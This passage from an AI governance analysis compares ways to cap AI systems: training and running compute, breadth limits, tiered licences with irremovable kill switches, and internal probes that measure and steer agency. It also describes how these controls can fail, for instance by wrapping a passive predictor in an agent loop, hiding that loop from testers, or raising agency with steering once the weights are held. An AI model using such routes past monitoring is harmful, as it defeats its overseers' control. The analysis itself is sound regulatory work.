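Testing for rare harms requires very large trials. In the earlier example, a predictor raised an amateur's chance of a successful attack from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance is below 0.4 per cent, testers would need about 750 realistic attempts, all of them failures. The trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants. Regulators will therefore have to use easier substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory methods, and set the legal limit well below the level they fear.

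### Limiting breadth

A law could instead leave narrow systems free and cap general ones. MIRI's exceptions for specific applications work this way, and Aguirre would give narrow systems a safe harbour from the strictest liability. Many narrow systems use too little computation for a cap on it to affect them much. Aguirre says AlphaFold used one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, which puts it far below the 10²² FLOP at which MIRI's monitoring starts.

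Aguirre calls a system general if it has a wide scope, can do tasks its developers did not train it for, and can learn new ones. Real systems fall between narrow and general. A predictor for heart disease has to read trial reports, so it will learn statistics, some chemistry and a good deal about how doctors write. Aguirre expects developers under a cap to spend perhaps half their computation on general training and half on a narrower range of tasks, producing systems that are superhuman in a few fields and near human level elsewhere. A regulator would have to decide whether such a system was narrow.

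Developers could also build a broad system from narrow ones. Forty specialised predictors, with software that sends each question to the right one, would answer almost as wide a range of questions as a general predictor. Aguirre welcomes such combinations because people can inspect the connections between the parts. He would add up the computation behind all the parts. A breadth limit applied to each predictor separately would miss the combination.

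Limiting the exemption to narrow systems does least to prevent misuse in biology, where a small specialised model may be the dangerous one. Aguirre suggests putting an expert virology system in a stricter class even if it is narrow and takes no actions. But the same limit would restrict Scientist AI, because its designers want one system to reason across every field, which is what distinguishes it from AlphaFold.

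### Licences that tighten with capability

Aguirre's licensing system has five tiers. A system weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence would need no licence. One strong in only one of these could need approval before release, depending on its risk and use. A system strong in two would need the registration and safety case described earlier. A system strong in all three would need approval of its security plan before training. Before release, its developer would have to guarantee limits on the risk of major harm and show that the system had a kill switch nobody could remove. Any system above 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second, would remain illegal until governments agreed to lift the cap.

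The laboratory predictor is strong in generality and intelligence, so its tier depends on its autonomy. As in the test for passive systems, autonomy includes what somebody could easily make the system do. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, perhaps because the agent loops that hobbyists began building with it soon after its release did not work very well. A better predictor in the same loop would complete more tasks, so improvement alone could move the laboratory predictor into the stricter tier without any change to its design.

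Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. Aguirre suggests training systems with little ability to plan, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do, much like LawZero's ban on questions about agents. Aguirre also wants regulators to assume that people will remove any guardrail they can from a widely available model, and that private models will spread too unless their security is very strong. Licensing officers who accepted these assumptions would judge a predictor as if a hostile owner already had it.

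They could demand only limited proof. Aguirre wants a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as aviation regulators do. But aircraft build up a safety record over millions of flight hours, and a predictor has no comparable record for catastrophes. On the earlier estimate, an uncapped predictor might be worth having if it added less than a one in 8,000 chance of catastrophe a year. Showing this from experience alone would take about 24,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. The safety case would therefore have to rely on theory, and nobody can yet calculate C and R, the quantities LawZero's theorem depends on.

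Licences let an agency vary access by capability, which a fixed cap does not. The agency could let the public download a weak predictor, restrict a stronger one to vetted researchers, and keep the strongest in a guarded building. But a rival government learns little from a national licence. Aguirre proposes that international bodies might eventually review safety cases, which would require states to show one another how their best predictors work.

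### Capping agency instead

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose a ceiling on agency instead of capability. They would measure three features: preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking a person), and goal persistence (how persistently it pursues a goal when it meets obstacles). A simple classifier, called a probe, would estimate each feature from the activity inside the network. Software could then push that activity up or down until the estimate matched a target between −1 and 1.

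Regulators could use the readings to set limits for each industry, and insurers could use them to set premiums. Boddy and Joseph also want hard ceilings that no developer may exceed, comparable to emission standards, but give no values for them. They present the scheme as a partial alternative to Scientist AI that would keep some of the benefits of agents, and say it still needs testing across different uses and designs.

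A graded measure of agency would serve an exemption better than a yes-or-no test. However, Boddy and Joseph deliberately separate agency from intelligence, which Bengio and colleagues treat as one of agency's three pillars. Boddy and Joseph's measure would give the laboratory predictor and a far more intelligent successor the same reading, so a cap on it would be a more precise version of Rule A.

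The reading could also miss a converted predictor. In the bicycle shop, the goal is in the text of each query and the persistence comes from the software's record of past actions, so a probe inside the network might find little of either. Testers could measure the predictor with the loop running, but only if they knew about the loop. Someone with the weights could also use the sliders to raise agency.

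### The five ceilings compared

The table compares the five capability ceilings. The credibility column concerns whether rival states could detect a breach and respond before a forbidden agent was running.

| Ceiling | Misuse | Conversion | Credibility between states | Scientific cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Misses small biological models | Limits the converted agent until efficiency gains loosen the cap | Strongest, because large runs need many chips that inspectors can find | High for general predictors, low for most narrow ones |
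| Running compute | Weak, because an attacker may need few answers | Restricts large groups of agents more than a single one | Weak, because a finished predictor runs on few chips | Low at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, high at a level that would prevent conversion |
| Tested capabilities | Most direct, if testers draw out the full ability | Good only if testers include agent loops | Weak, because rivals must trust the tests | Low outside the dangerous subjects |
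| Breadth | Poor for specialised biology | Good, because a narrow predictor makes a narrow agent | Moderate, because people can combine narrow systems in private | High for research that crosses fields |
| Licences | Good while the operator controls every copy | Poor after theft or if the operator wants an agent | Weak without foreign inspectors | Moderate, mainly delay and restricted access |

Scher and colleagues and Aguirre both combine several of these designs. Compute limits and capability tests complement each other particularly well. An inspector can enforce a compute limit before a dangerous system exists, but as training methods improve, the same limit allows more capable systems. Tests can measure how much more capable. If new predictors trained with 10²³ FLOP score as well as older ones trained with 10²⁴, the technical body has grounds to cut the limit tenfold.

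Tests can show how far efficiency has improved between two generations of predictors even if they miss some of what each can do, as long as they miss a similar share for both. The comparison would mislead if a new training method changed that share. This is a real possibility for the first predictors trained LawZero's way, because they will answer in probabilities while the older models wrote text.
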